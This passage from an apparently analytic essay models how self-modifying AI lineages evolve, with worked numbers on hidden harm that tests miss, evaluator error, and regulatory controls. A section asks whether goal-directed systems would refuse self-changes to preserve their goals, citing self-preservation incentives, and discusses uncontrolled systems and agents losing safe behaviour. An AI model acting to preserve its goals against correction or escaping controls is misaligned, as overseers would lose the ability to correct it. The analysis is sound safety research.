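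In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, people can favour helpful systems by restoring them first after a shared failure. This selects for helpful behaviour only if people can tell which systems helped and the systems cannot restore themselves. The behaviour gradually disappears when restrictions end and nothing else rewards it, so controls also have to last. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how the agents' abilities grow as more are added.

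### Harm that tests miss

Fast change is more dangerous if its harm appears late. Suppose each change a lineage keeps has a 1% chance of breaking an ability it is not currently using. After 100 changes, the lineage has a 63% chance of having lost at least one such ability. A lineage that changes ten times as fast reaches that point in a tenth of the time, and its test scores might not fall at all. The LTEE's hypermutators kept improving on glucose while they became worse at growing on other foods.

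Harm that appears late weakens the argument that changing conditions favor faster self-change. Defenders who alter a lineage's surroundings give it an advantage for adapting quickly, but they also make it need abilities it had stopped using. A lineage that has changed quickly for a long time would have lost more of those abilities than a slower one, so it may do well in the first few shifts and fail in a later one.

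People can see some harm at once, even if the lineage cannot. A system that frequently malfunctions attracts attention, and every shutdown adds to the losses in Crawley and Tanaka's equation. In their example, raising those losses by a tenth moves the threshold for growth from about 463 members to about 950, so a growing population of 600 would begin to shrink. The threshold is this sensitive because the example assumes that collaboration helps only a little.

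An evaluator can also reward the wrong behaviour, and Lo and Zhao show that generating more variants then only gets the lineage to that behaviour sooner. Selection on actual reproduction can correct this, but slowly. Suppose that taking the first action 60% of the time is best, the evaluator rewards taking it 55% of the time, and one member in 10,000 takes it 60% of the time. By their formula, these members need about 1,800 generations to become common, because the evaluator's small error gives them only a small advantage.

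Rapid change may also alter which versions succeed. In the biological model that Harris reviews, a less fit version can beat a fitter one if random changes harm it less, which biologists call survival of the flattest. Suppose that ten traits vary and that each copying shifts every trait by about a tenth of the distance over which fitness falls off. The fitter version then grows at about 61% of its maximum. A version that is 20% less fit at its best, but tolerates shifts twice as large, grows at about 62% of the fitter version's maximum, so it narrowly wins. Harris warns that the model suits DNA better than self-designing AI, because it assumes that changes are as easy to reverse as to make.

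### Would a goal-directed system refuse?

A system that pursues a goal might have its own reason to change slowly. It would judge a proposed change by its present goal, and a successor with a different goal would work towards something else. This extends Omohundro's 2008 argument that capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

Suppose a change makes the successor more effective by a fraction *s* but alters its goal with probability *g*, and that a successor with an altered goal is worth nothing to the original. The system should accept the change only if

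(1 − *g*)(1 + *s*) > 1

For an improvement of 10%, this means a *g* below about 9%. Large changes would often fail this test, because they are more likely to alter the goal and harder to check. Small risks also add up. If each change had a 2% chance of altering the goal, only about 13% of lines of descent would still have the original goal after 100 changes. Shao and colleagues found that agents lost some of their safe behaviour as they modified themselves, which suggests the risk is real, although a habit of refusing harmful requests is not the same as a goal.

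The system could reduce the risk by keeping its old version running beside the new one. This protects better against a faulty successor than against one with a different goal, which would compete with the original for the same computers. The system would also need a way to measure *g*, and checking a successor's goals is harder than checking how well it performs a task.

The strength of this brake would depend on whether AI systems have stable goals that they act to protect. Boudry doubts that a drive for self-preservation comes with intelligence, and thinks it has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. If that is right, the first uncontrolled systems might have no objection to changing themselves.

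Selection could favor faster change even if most AI systems objected to it. Suppose that 99% of copies refuse all changes and 1% accept ten per copying cycle. If tests catch 99% of the harm, the fitness of the copies that accept changes rises by about 0.85% per cycle. They make up half of the population after about 33 cycles, however good the others' reasons for refusing.

The same calculation can favour copies that refuse to change themselves faster. If tests catch only 90% of the harm, the willing copies lose 0.5% per cycle on average. After 33 cycles, their share falls from 1% to about 0.06%, if selection among them is too weak to matter. With many willing copies, some would acquire improvements without much damage and could spread anyway, as the first hypermutators did.

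Selection can override an AI lineage's refusal to change itself faster only if some copies do not share that refusal. Bacteria cannot avoid such differences, because mutations keep disabling their DNA repair genes. Digital copying can be exact, so if every copy refused, selection would have no differences to act on. The lineage would also have no way to adapt if conditions changed.
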